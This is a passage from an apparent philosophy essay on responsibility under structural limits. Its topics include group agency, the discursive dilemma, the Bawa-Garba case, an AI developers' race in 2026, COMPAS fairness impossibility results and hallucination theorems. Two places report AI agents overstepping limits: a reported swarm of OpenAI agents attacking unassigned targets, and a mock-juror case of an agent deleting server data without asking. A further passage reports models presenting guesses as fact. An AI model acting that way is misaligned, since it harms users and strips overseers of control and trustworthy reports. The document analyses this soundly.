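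A structural limit could mean that an organization fails the condition about freedom. But List points out that a company's board may have considered a safer option and rejected it. In that case the company had an alternative, which the board's minutes may prove.

Individualists object that talk of groups as agents is a figure of speech. Anthony Quinton wrote that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, we mean only that most industrial workers are. List agrees that the working class may be too loosely connected to be an agent. But he argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them, and that this gives us some reason to think the beliefs and goals are real. His argument seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that a firm is a moral agent, since an economist can predict a firm's prices without supposing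 that it has a conscience. To find out whether it is one, we have to look at each firm's procedures.

### A closure that most of the board opposed

Suppose the clinic's three-member board has a rule that it will close the six beds only if ten beds would meet the expected demand *and* the clinic needs the savings to keep its dialysis unit open.

| | Ten beds are enough | The savings are needed | Close the beds |
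|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bilal | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote directly on closing the beds, the beds stay open by two votes to one. If they vote on the two questions instead, both answers are yes, so the board closes the beds even though Bilal and Carla oppose closing them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. A board that wants its decisions to follow from its stated reasons will sometimes have to do what most of its members oppose.

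In this example Ana at least wanted the closure, but with three questions a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. List describes a court that must decide whether the defendant did something, whether the contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. The defendant is liable only if all three answers are yes. Each of the three judges answers yes to a different two of the questions, so all three think he is not liable. Yet a majority answers yes to each question, so a court that reasons from those majorities will find him liable.

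If we held only supporters of a decision responsible for it, nobody would be responsible for that verdict. List concludes that the members' responsibility may add up to less than the group's.

An individualist can reply that Bilal and Carla know how the votes have come out. They could ask for another vote or accept the closure because they think the procedure is fair, and we can judge either choice. This reply is good for three people in one room but weaker for a ferry company, whose crew and directors may each see only a small part of what the company is doing.

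Individualists also argue that a group can act only through its members, so we should be able to divide its responsibility among them. List answers that a person's cerebellum contributes to her actions without being the agent who performs them. But an employee, unlike a cerebellum, can refuse to cooperate. List accepts that employees who carry out a decision, directors who authorize it and founders who designed the procedures may all be responsible for their own parts, so blaming the company doesn't settle whether they are also to blame.

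List also calls it a non sequitur to infer that a company must be responsible just because nobody else could be blamed. But he suggests that the law could require powerful organizations to show, before they are licensed, that they have the procedures a responsible agent needs. Under that proposal, a ferry company too disorganized to be responsible should never have been allowed to run a ferry, and its disorganization would be a reason to question whoever licensed it.

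### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in the title of his 1980 article, "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands". At the clinic, one person may have underestimated winter demand, another may have left out the cost of transferring patients, and the ministry may have cut the grant before the board voted.

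Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organization. He thought we should ask whether each official's conduct contributed to the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. This approach is slow, but it does not let people escape judgment merely because many were involved.

If five board members all vote to close the beds and only three votes were needed, each member can truthfully say that her own vote changed nothing. But all five still contributed under the causal test that Barry and Ferracioli apply to buyers of expensive flats, and that List also suggests, because each vote is a necessary part of some group of three votes that was enough to pass the decision.

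### Reason's two approaches to error

For junior staff, the problem is instead that an investigation may stop with them. "Human error: models and management", a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal* by the psychologist James Reason, describes two ways of investigating an error. In the *person approach*, investigators look for forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness in whoever made the mistake, and the remedies are discipline, retraining and shame. In the *system approach*, they assume that competent people will make mistakes, and they look for what made this one likely and why nothing caught it before it did harm.

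James Reason compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes briefly line up. Some holes are slips by staff at the time, and others are conditions that managers or designers created long before, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts.

Reason favoured the system approach, but he did not propose to abolish blame. His 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* includes a *substitution test*, which he credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator asks whether a colleague with similar training and experience would probably have behaved differently, given how things looked at the time. If not, blaming the person is inappropriate. The test resembles the replacement test for structural explanations, but its purpose is to find out whether someone has an excuse. Reason reported that investigators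 in aviation maintenance had judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless.

The substitution test would seem to clear the clerks in the licensing office where everyone takes bribes. Reason avoids this result by first asking whether the person meant to cause harm or knowingly broke a workable safety rule, and he applies the test only to honest mistakes. Even then, a bad habit shared by a whole profession would pass the test, and that may be a reason to criticize the profession.

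### The Bawa-Garba case

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician who had recently returned from maternity leave, was treating him. She first thought he had gastroenteritis and was slow to recognize how ill he was. She did not ask the consultant to examine him when they discussed her patients that afternoon. In the evening she briefly stopped his resuscitation because she mistook him for another child, although this did not cause his death.

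Much else had gone wrong that day. Bawa-Garba was covering for an absent colleague, the consultant was away from the hospital until the afternoon, and there were problems with nurse staffing. A computer failure delayed blood results for hours.

Prosecutors charged her and two nurses, but not the hospital trust that employed them. In November 2015 a jury convicted her of manslaughter by gross negligence, which in English law requires a breach of duty bad enough to be a crime. She received a suspended prison sentence. In 2017 a tribunal suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, thought that too lenient and appealed. The High Court struck her off the medical register, but seven months later the Court of Appeal restored the one-year suspension.

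| Decision | What it assumed about limits and fault |
|---|---|
| Jury convicts, November 2015 | A doctor's failures can be criminal even if others around her also failed |
| Tribunal suspends her, June 2017 | The failures around her reduced her culpability and bore on the right penalty |
| High Court strikes her off, January 2018 | The jury had heard about those failures and convicted anyway, so the tribunal could not take a milder view of her guilt |
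| Court of Appeal restores the suspension, August 2018 | The verdict settled that she was guilty, but the tribunal had a different question to answer and could consider the whole context |

Juries give no reasons, so we can only infer this one's assumptions from its verdict. None of the four decisions treated the hospital's failures as a complete defence. The High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed about how far a guilty verdict also settles how blameworthy someone is. The Court of Appeal's view seems better, because a person can be guilty of a crime and still have had fewer good options than most people who commit it. A tribunal deciding whether a doctor can safely return to work also needs to know which of the failures were hers.

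Many doctors protested that they could have made the same mistakes, which amounts to saying that she passes the substitution test. It is hard to be sure. Hindsight may make the danger seem more obvious than it was, and doctors who sympathize with her may overestimate how easily they would have missed it. The answer also depends on the act. Any colleague would have had to wait for the blood results, but it is less clear whether most would have asked the consultant to see Jack that afternoon. An investigator should apply the test to each act separately, much as we separated the clinic's shortage of beds from what the nurses told the patients.

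### What competition rules out

Company directors are more likely to say that a competitor would have done the same or worse. To see what this defence shows, suppose two firms are developing a risky technology. Each can *race* (develop it as fast as possible) or *pace* itself (wait for its safety work to catch up). The numbers rank the outcomes for each firm from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with firm A's rank first.

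| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because A and B each get a better result by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced themselves.

A can truthfully say "We cannot make the industry stop", because A chooses only the row and B chooses the column. But "We cannot stop" is false, because A can always choose the top row, even though it loses one point by doing so if B is racing. B's conduct is a soft constraint on what A can achieve for the industry, but A's reluctance to lose a point is not a constraint on A.

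A could lose much more than a point. It might go bankrupt, or its shareholders might sue the directors. Pacing might then be too much to ask of A, just as it was too much to ask Lisa and Larry to give up the larger wage, but it would still be possible.

A better version of the defence depends on what happens to everyone else. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% when both firms race. If A alone paces itself, the chance might fall to 8% because one fewer firm is taking risks, or rise to 12% because A was the more careful firm and B now has the market to itself. If it would rise, A has a good moral reason to keep racing. That reason would justify racing rather than excuse it, but the defence needs evidence that the risk would rise, and firms have an interest in believing that it would.

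The payoffs can also change. If a government imposed a fine worth two points on any firm that raced, each firm would do better by pacing, whatever the other did. If both firms preferred pacing together to any other outcome, no fine would be needed, but each would need some assurance that the other was not secretly racing.

### AI developers in 2026

Companies that build the most capable AI systems say they are in a race of this kind. The AI industry as a whole is not a group agent. Curzon's *Expanding Individualism* (2015) notes that people can take part in a social structure without sharing any intention, and that accounts of responsibility designed for tightly organized groups do not fit such structures. An individual AI company is much more like the organizations List has in mind.

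Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more powerful. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, including that the new version abandons commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revision changed Anthropic's promises without changing what it was able to do.

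In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, gave a reason for not slowing down alone. According to The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, they thought that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that it could make everyone less safe if it merely allowed the least careful developers to catch up. They were making the 12% argument, not claiming that Anthropic was unable to slow down.

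In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of an open letter from July. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever anyone else did, but the rest of the plan depended on other companies and governments.

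Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticized Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, for promising to let outsiders watch but not promising to slow down alone. Letting outsiders watch was the only thing he promised to do alone, although he described the same dangers over which Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from the company.

That was fair in September but out of date by the end of November. By then Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026,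 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* links the gap to pressure from investors to keep up.

The delay shows that Anthropic could pace itself to some extent without an agreement binding its competitors, but not that it could have stopped for a year and survived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that if Anthropic stopped believing that people could build AI safely, "we would stop". These statements are consistent if he means that nobody can stop the whole field but Anthropic could stop its own development.

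He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. Someone who believes this cannot also say that the industry's structure determines the outcome.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The company writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It admits that competition, limited time and immature science shape its own work, but adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." Anthropic describes a limit without offering it as an excuse, though the value of this declaration depends on who can hold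 the company to it.

### The case for the developers and the case against

The best argument for Anthropic's strategy is that a careful company can do more good inside the industry than outside it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators the same day Amodei announced it, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Amodei can also point to costly decisions, such as delaying the release of a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

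Critics reply that Anthropic is part of the pressure it complains about. In the table, A and B can each say that they race because the other does. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises the objection that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, argued that if a company so worried about AI builds it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti (2025) quotes him in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but judges that Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

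Others doubt that Anthropic has given up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic had also told prospective investors in October, before its stock market listing, about a delay of more than a month. In November the evaluator METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's credibility on safety.

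The motive for a delay, whether commercial or sincere, does not show whether the delay is useful or long enough. The most important question is how other developers would respond if Anthropic slowed down much more, and there is little evidence about that. Altman's promise suggests that they sometimes follow an example, but letting evaluators in is probably a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a new model. The 12% argument is serious but so far unproven.

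### What a company or its staff can still do

Even a company that cannot slow its competitors can usually disclose what it knows. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Competition may explain why Boeing hurried, but hiding the limitations was a separate choice, as it would be to tell the four patients that they were not ill. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators inside Anthropic could publish unfavourable findings, although the company could remove sensitive information.

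Competitors can also try to coordinate, but antitrust law is a real obstacle. An agreement to slow down could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver, but some lawmakers and smaller companies suspect that it would strengthen the largest developers, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports. The companies can't grant themselves the waiver, so they can fairly cite the law as a limit on coordination, but not to explain what each of them does alone.

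A company can lobby for a law that binds everyone. Such a law would work like the fine on racing. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* later made that charge, arguing that only established companies could afford to comply. The charge may be true of only some rules, so it should be checked against what a company asks for. Calvin, for example, objected that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

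Without leaving the industry, a company can decline a contract, hold back a model or postpone a training run, and its employees can refuse to work on any of these. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack by its agents. Refusing may achieve little if someone else does the work the next day, but the person who refused has at least not done it.

Finally, people can leave. Joe Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, left about two weeks before Coxon and said he would work on independent evaluations of AI. People who leave give up whatever influence they had inside, and someone with a family to support may not be able to afford it, so it would be harsh to blame everyone who stays. But an employee who stays to make the company more careful should be able to say, after a year or two, what she has tried to change.

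## Mathematical limits on AI systems and the choices they leave

A developer that blames its competitors for its haste is citing an incentive, which it could resist if it accepted the loss. A developer that cites a theorem seems to have a better defence, since no amount of money or effort can achieve what has been proven impossible. People have used theorems to answer the complaints that two kinds of AI system are flawed, with risk scores in American criminal courts being unfair to Black defendants and chatbots stating falsehoods as if they were facts.

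### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. It uses a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, work and housing, but not race. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and white defendants with their records over the next two years. In the figures below, from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a medium or high score counts as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

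| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Had a medium or high score, and did reoffend | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to figures like those in the last row. A high score was about equally reliable for both groups, so the company held that the tool treated them alike. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) quotes the company's explanation that the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores. ProPublica replied that things look very different to defendants wrongly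 classed as future criminals.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a mistake in ProPublica's data raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, when a simple correction gives 36.2%. The correction changes the figures in the last row but has little effect on the two error rates, so it does not settle the dispute.

### Why the error rates could not all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects Northpointe's measure to ProPublica's. For any group,

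FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

where

- p, the *base rate*, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend;
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get the high-risk label anyway;
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.

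Suppose a tool has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The tool misses 10 of them and correctly flags the other 40 as future reoffenders. Those 40 must be 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people in total, including 10 of the 50 who do not reoffend. Its false positive rate is therefore 20%. In the second group, only 20 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 others, so its false positive rate is 5%.

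So the label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, but a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be labeled. A designer could equalize the false positive rates only by letting the label's reliability or the share of missed reoffenders differ between the groups. Raising the rate to 20% in the second group would mean labeling 16 harmless people along with the 16 reoffenders, so the label would be right only half the time. Lowering the rate to 5% in the first group while keeping the label equally reliable would mean missing 40 of the 50 reoffenders.

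In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With an equally reliable label, some imbalance in the error rates was therefore unavoidable, but the theorem did not require this one. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, according to the formula. That is still far below the 45% for Black defendants, but COMPAS would no longer have missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders. The calculation does not show whether any tool could have achieved this with the available data.

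Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are *calibrated* within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend.
2. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

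All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. If the base rates are the same, giving everyone the same score meets all three, but such scores would be useless to a court. A tool can come very close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

The proof applies to human judges as much as to software, so a court can't avoid the conflict by going back to human judgment. This is the strongest kind of structural limit, and it refutes the accusation that Northpointe should have met all of these standards at once.

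### Which standard to give up

The theorem does not determine which standard a designer should give up. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two sides' measures have different uses. Northpointe's measure, equal reliability, is relevant to what a judge should believe about a person with a given score. But fairness usually concerns what we do to people, so she thinks equal reliability is a poor test of it.

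She prefers to compare false alarms with missed cases within each group. In her invented example, a positive result on a medical test is right about 75% of the time for both Greens and Blues. But the test gives false alarms to 20 of the 34 healthy Greens and misses 6 of the 66 sick ones. It gives false alarms to 5 of the 62 healthy Blues and misses 22 of the 38 sick ones. If a parole tool had the same figures, its mistakes would tend to keep Greens in prison and let Blues out.

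Hellman treats this difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, though she does not claim that the difference itself is unfair. She proposes making the tool more accurate, which may mean letting it use race, because a factor such as unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. She thinks American law forbids such uses of race less often than designers assume.

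Other philosophers doubt that equal error rates matter in themselves for fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues from an example in which each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then sent at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads for everyone whose coin is labelled above 50%.

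Suppose each person in two rooms has a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. Room A has twelve people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins, while room B has ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. A program predicts heads for every coin labeled above 50% and tails for the rest. If the coins land in exact proportion to their labels, ten people in each room get heads. The program wrongly predicts heads for three people in room A and four in room B, and wrongly predicts tails for one in room A and four in room B. The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal. Nobody is treated unfairly because of their room, since the error rates differ only because room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Hedden considers eleven statistical standards and concludes that only calibration may be necessary for fairness.

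In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden, written with three colleagues, which argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different standards. Hedden grants that his rooms are unlike races, because nobody has oppressed people for being in room B and the room doesn't affect how a coin lands. He answers, correctly, that one clear case is enough to show that a standard is not necessary for fairness, but this doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. He accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that the injustice may lie in the society or in how officials use the scores. In practice, his view and Hellman's both require someone to find out why the error rates differ.

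If Hedden is right, the theorem is also a weaker excuse than it seemed. A company could no longer cite the theorem to claim that some unfairness was inevitable, because fairness would not require meeting all the criteria that the theorem shows to be incompatible.

All of these standards compare groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers complaints that do not depend on how anyone else fares. A defendant jailed because of a prediction might say that the state should not lock people up for what they may do later. Neither equal error rates nor a proof that they are impossible would address that complaint.

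### Whether to use the score, and for what

People also decide what happens after a high score. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average punishment between two groups is the extra penalty for a high score multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a medium or high score added 60 days in jail, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about 13 more days in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If the score added only 10 days, the difference would be about two days, although the tool would make the same errors. A high score can also bring a benefit, as when officials use it to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble.

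Green bases a programme of reform on this idea. He says the strict impossibility applies only to satisfying every mathematical definition of fairness when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. Reformers can therefore reduce the inequality or change the decisions. Better access to education, welfare and housing could reduce differences in reoffending. Courts could also jail fewer people, whatever their scores. Green reports that several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, with no observed rise in reoffending.

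He adds that a perfect tool would satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's, because perfect prediction is one of the theorem's exceptions. But he argues that discrimination has put Black Americans in conditions that raise their risk of committing crimes. If so, courts using a perfect tool would still jail a larger share of Black Americans, in effect punishing them for conditions that other people created.

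Defenders of risk scores reply that the formulas make officials state openly which errors they are willing to accept. Green thinks this clarity comes from considering only two options, release and detention. His critics could also say that "escaping" is too strong a word. A judge with forty cases tomorrow cannot provide housing, and as long as base rates differ, the theorem applies to any imperfect tool, even one that directs people to help. That objection is fair for the judge, but the legislature has much more time and power.

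The base rates also need checking. Hellman points out that researchers count arrests, because no record exists of everyone who reoffends. If the police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, the measured difference in base rates will be too large. She cites a Supreme Court case from the 1970s in which Oklahoma used figures on drunk driving to defend a higher drinking age for men. Justice Brennan suspected that the police arrested reckless young men but took reckless young women home. Chouldechova treats base rates as outside the direct control of a tool's designer, but a police department can affect the measured rates because it controls whom its officers arrest.

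### Why a well-trained language model makes things up

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called *hallucinations*. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated models cannot avoid some of them. A model learns to predict text during pretraining, the first stage of training. It is calibrated if, roughly speaking, its probabilities match how often things actually occur.

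The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could work out from other facts. It implies that a calibrated model will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. The estimate comes from an older statistical method. If one in ten of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a species new to her is about one in ten.

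Similarly, if 10% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 10% of the birthdays in new text will be missing from the training data. A calibrated model therefore has to give unseen birthdays about 10% of its probability. Since nothing in the training data distinguishes the few true ones from the many false ones, nearly all the unseen birthdays the model produces will be wrong. This would happen with any network design, even if the training data contained no errors.

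A developer can fairly cite this result if someone complains that its pretrained model ought never to invent a birthday. But a chatbot usually gets more training after pretraining, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that such training may be needed to reduce these errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) states that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. A model with further training can abstain. For example, a program could answer from a list of checked facts and say "I don't know" to every other question. It would not make anything up, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

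According to Kalai and colleagues, a model that never errs cannot be calibrated in the way the theorem assumes. But developers don't have to keep their models calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and further training made it less so. With that training, the developer had already dropped the assumption that made the errors inevitable, but not in a way that removed them.

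*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a broader impossibility proof by Xu and colleagues (2024). They define hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer, and prove that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. If they are right, no developer can honestly promise a model that is never wrong. But a model that fails on some inputs might still be right about nearly everything people ask it.

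### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited tests that work this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. It adds that training on human ratings can make the problem worse, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

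Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns nothing. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, ordinary grading | Average score, 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 − (0.5 × 3) = −1 |
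| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − (0.25 × 3) = 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 − (0.1 × 3) = 0.6 |

Under ordinary grading, a model should answer even when it has only a 50% chance of being right, but under the new rule it should answer only if the chance is above 75%. The right threshold depends on the use, since 75% may be too strict for a crossword clue and much too lax for a drug dose.

Recent measurements suggest that models still guess without saying so. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a weak signal of error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong and so were 40.2% of unhedged ones. With a 75% threshold, those rates would give average scores of about −1.6 for hedged answers and −0.6 for unhedged ones, so the models would have scored better by declining every question. They might have declined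 more often if they had been told of the penalty.

The study also included questions that didn't specify what they referred to. Models sometimes asked for clarification, but when they chose a meaning themselves, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They noted the missing information or stated an assumption first in only 27 (5.7%) of 471 attempted answers. Neither theorem prevents a model from stating which of two people it assumes a question is about.

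*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers to some extent. This counts against a defence developers might offer, that a model cannot detect when it is guessing. Developers may still struggle to turn this self-assessment into honest wording in open conversation, and users may dislike a chatbot that often declines to answer. These difficulties are practical rather than mathematical, and more work might reduce them.

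Individual developers do not control the tests, and a developer whose model responds "I don't know" may drop in the rankings. Like the race between the two firms, this makes the better course harder but not impossible. The developer could publish how often its model is wrong and how often it abstains, alongside its test score.

### Which accusations a theorem answers

Whether a theorem rebuts an accusation depends on exactly what the accusation is. The table covers only the people who build, buy and use a model, not whether the model itself can be dishonest or blameworthy.

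| Accusation | Does a theorem answer it? |
|---|---|
| The risk score does not meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions | Yes, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect |
| The company sold the score as fair without publishing its error rates for each group | No |
| The county jailed people because of the score when it could have supervised them | No |
| The pretrained model invents some rare facts | Yes, if the model is calibrated |
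| The chatbot presents guesses as facts | No, because further training can teach it to abstain or hedge |
| The company told customers that the chatbot was never wrong | No, and Xu and colleagues' proof makes the accusation stronger |

A theorem showing that a failure is unavoidable can excuse the failure, but it can also make failing to warn people about it more serious. A company that knows its model is bound to make some mistakes has less excuse for selling it to a hospital without a warning. Likewise, a county that knows its risk score must treat two groups differently in some respect has less excuse for not telling the judges.

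The answers marked "yes" also depend on conditions that someone may be able to change. For example, the developer can give up calibration by training the model to abstain. Base rates are harder to change, and no software company could equalize them by itself.

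## Whether AI agents can be blamed

In one case that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave mock jurors, an AI agent deletes important business data from a shared server without asking anyone. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails advising him to make backups. One company supplied the agent, and a user set it to work. No theorem made the deletion unavoidable. But the company and the user may say they neither ordered nor expected it, and according to the wrong-subject argument, a machine cannot be guilty of anything. If their claims are true and the argument is sound, there may be nobody to blame.

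### Nobody responsible, or too many people

Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 article "The Responsibility Gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a machine will do if it goes on learning after it leaves the factory.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
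4. So for some of the harm such machines do, nobody is responsible.

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) quotes his warning that such gaps threaten "the moral framework of society".

The argument has the same weakness as Hayek's claim that nobody foresees market outcomes. A company may be unable to predict which file its agent will delete, but it can easily predict that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong one. The company can therefore be blamed if it didn't include a step asking the user to confirm. A gap in responsibility remains only if nobody could have expected that kind of harm, or if the harm happened even though everyone took reasonable care. The second case resembles the ordinary accidents people have always had to live with.

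In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", published the same year, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that a machine can be a source of evil without being responsible for it. For them, an agent is anything that responds to its surroundings, can change its state unprompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. They call such an agent "accountable", but it need not answer to anyone, so they mean nearly the opposite of what Watson meant by the word. The fitting responses are to modify the program, disconnect it or delete it.

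This lets the victim call the deletion an evil, and the AI agent its source, without calling the software guilty. It also keeps attention on repairs. But it does not fill Matthias's responsibility gap, because it leaves open whether any person is responsible.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem is too much responsibility. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to call it bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents some answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener infers that a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type.

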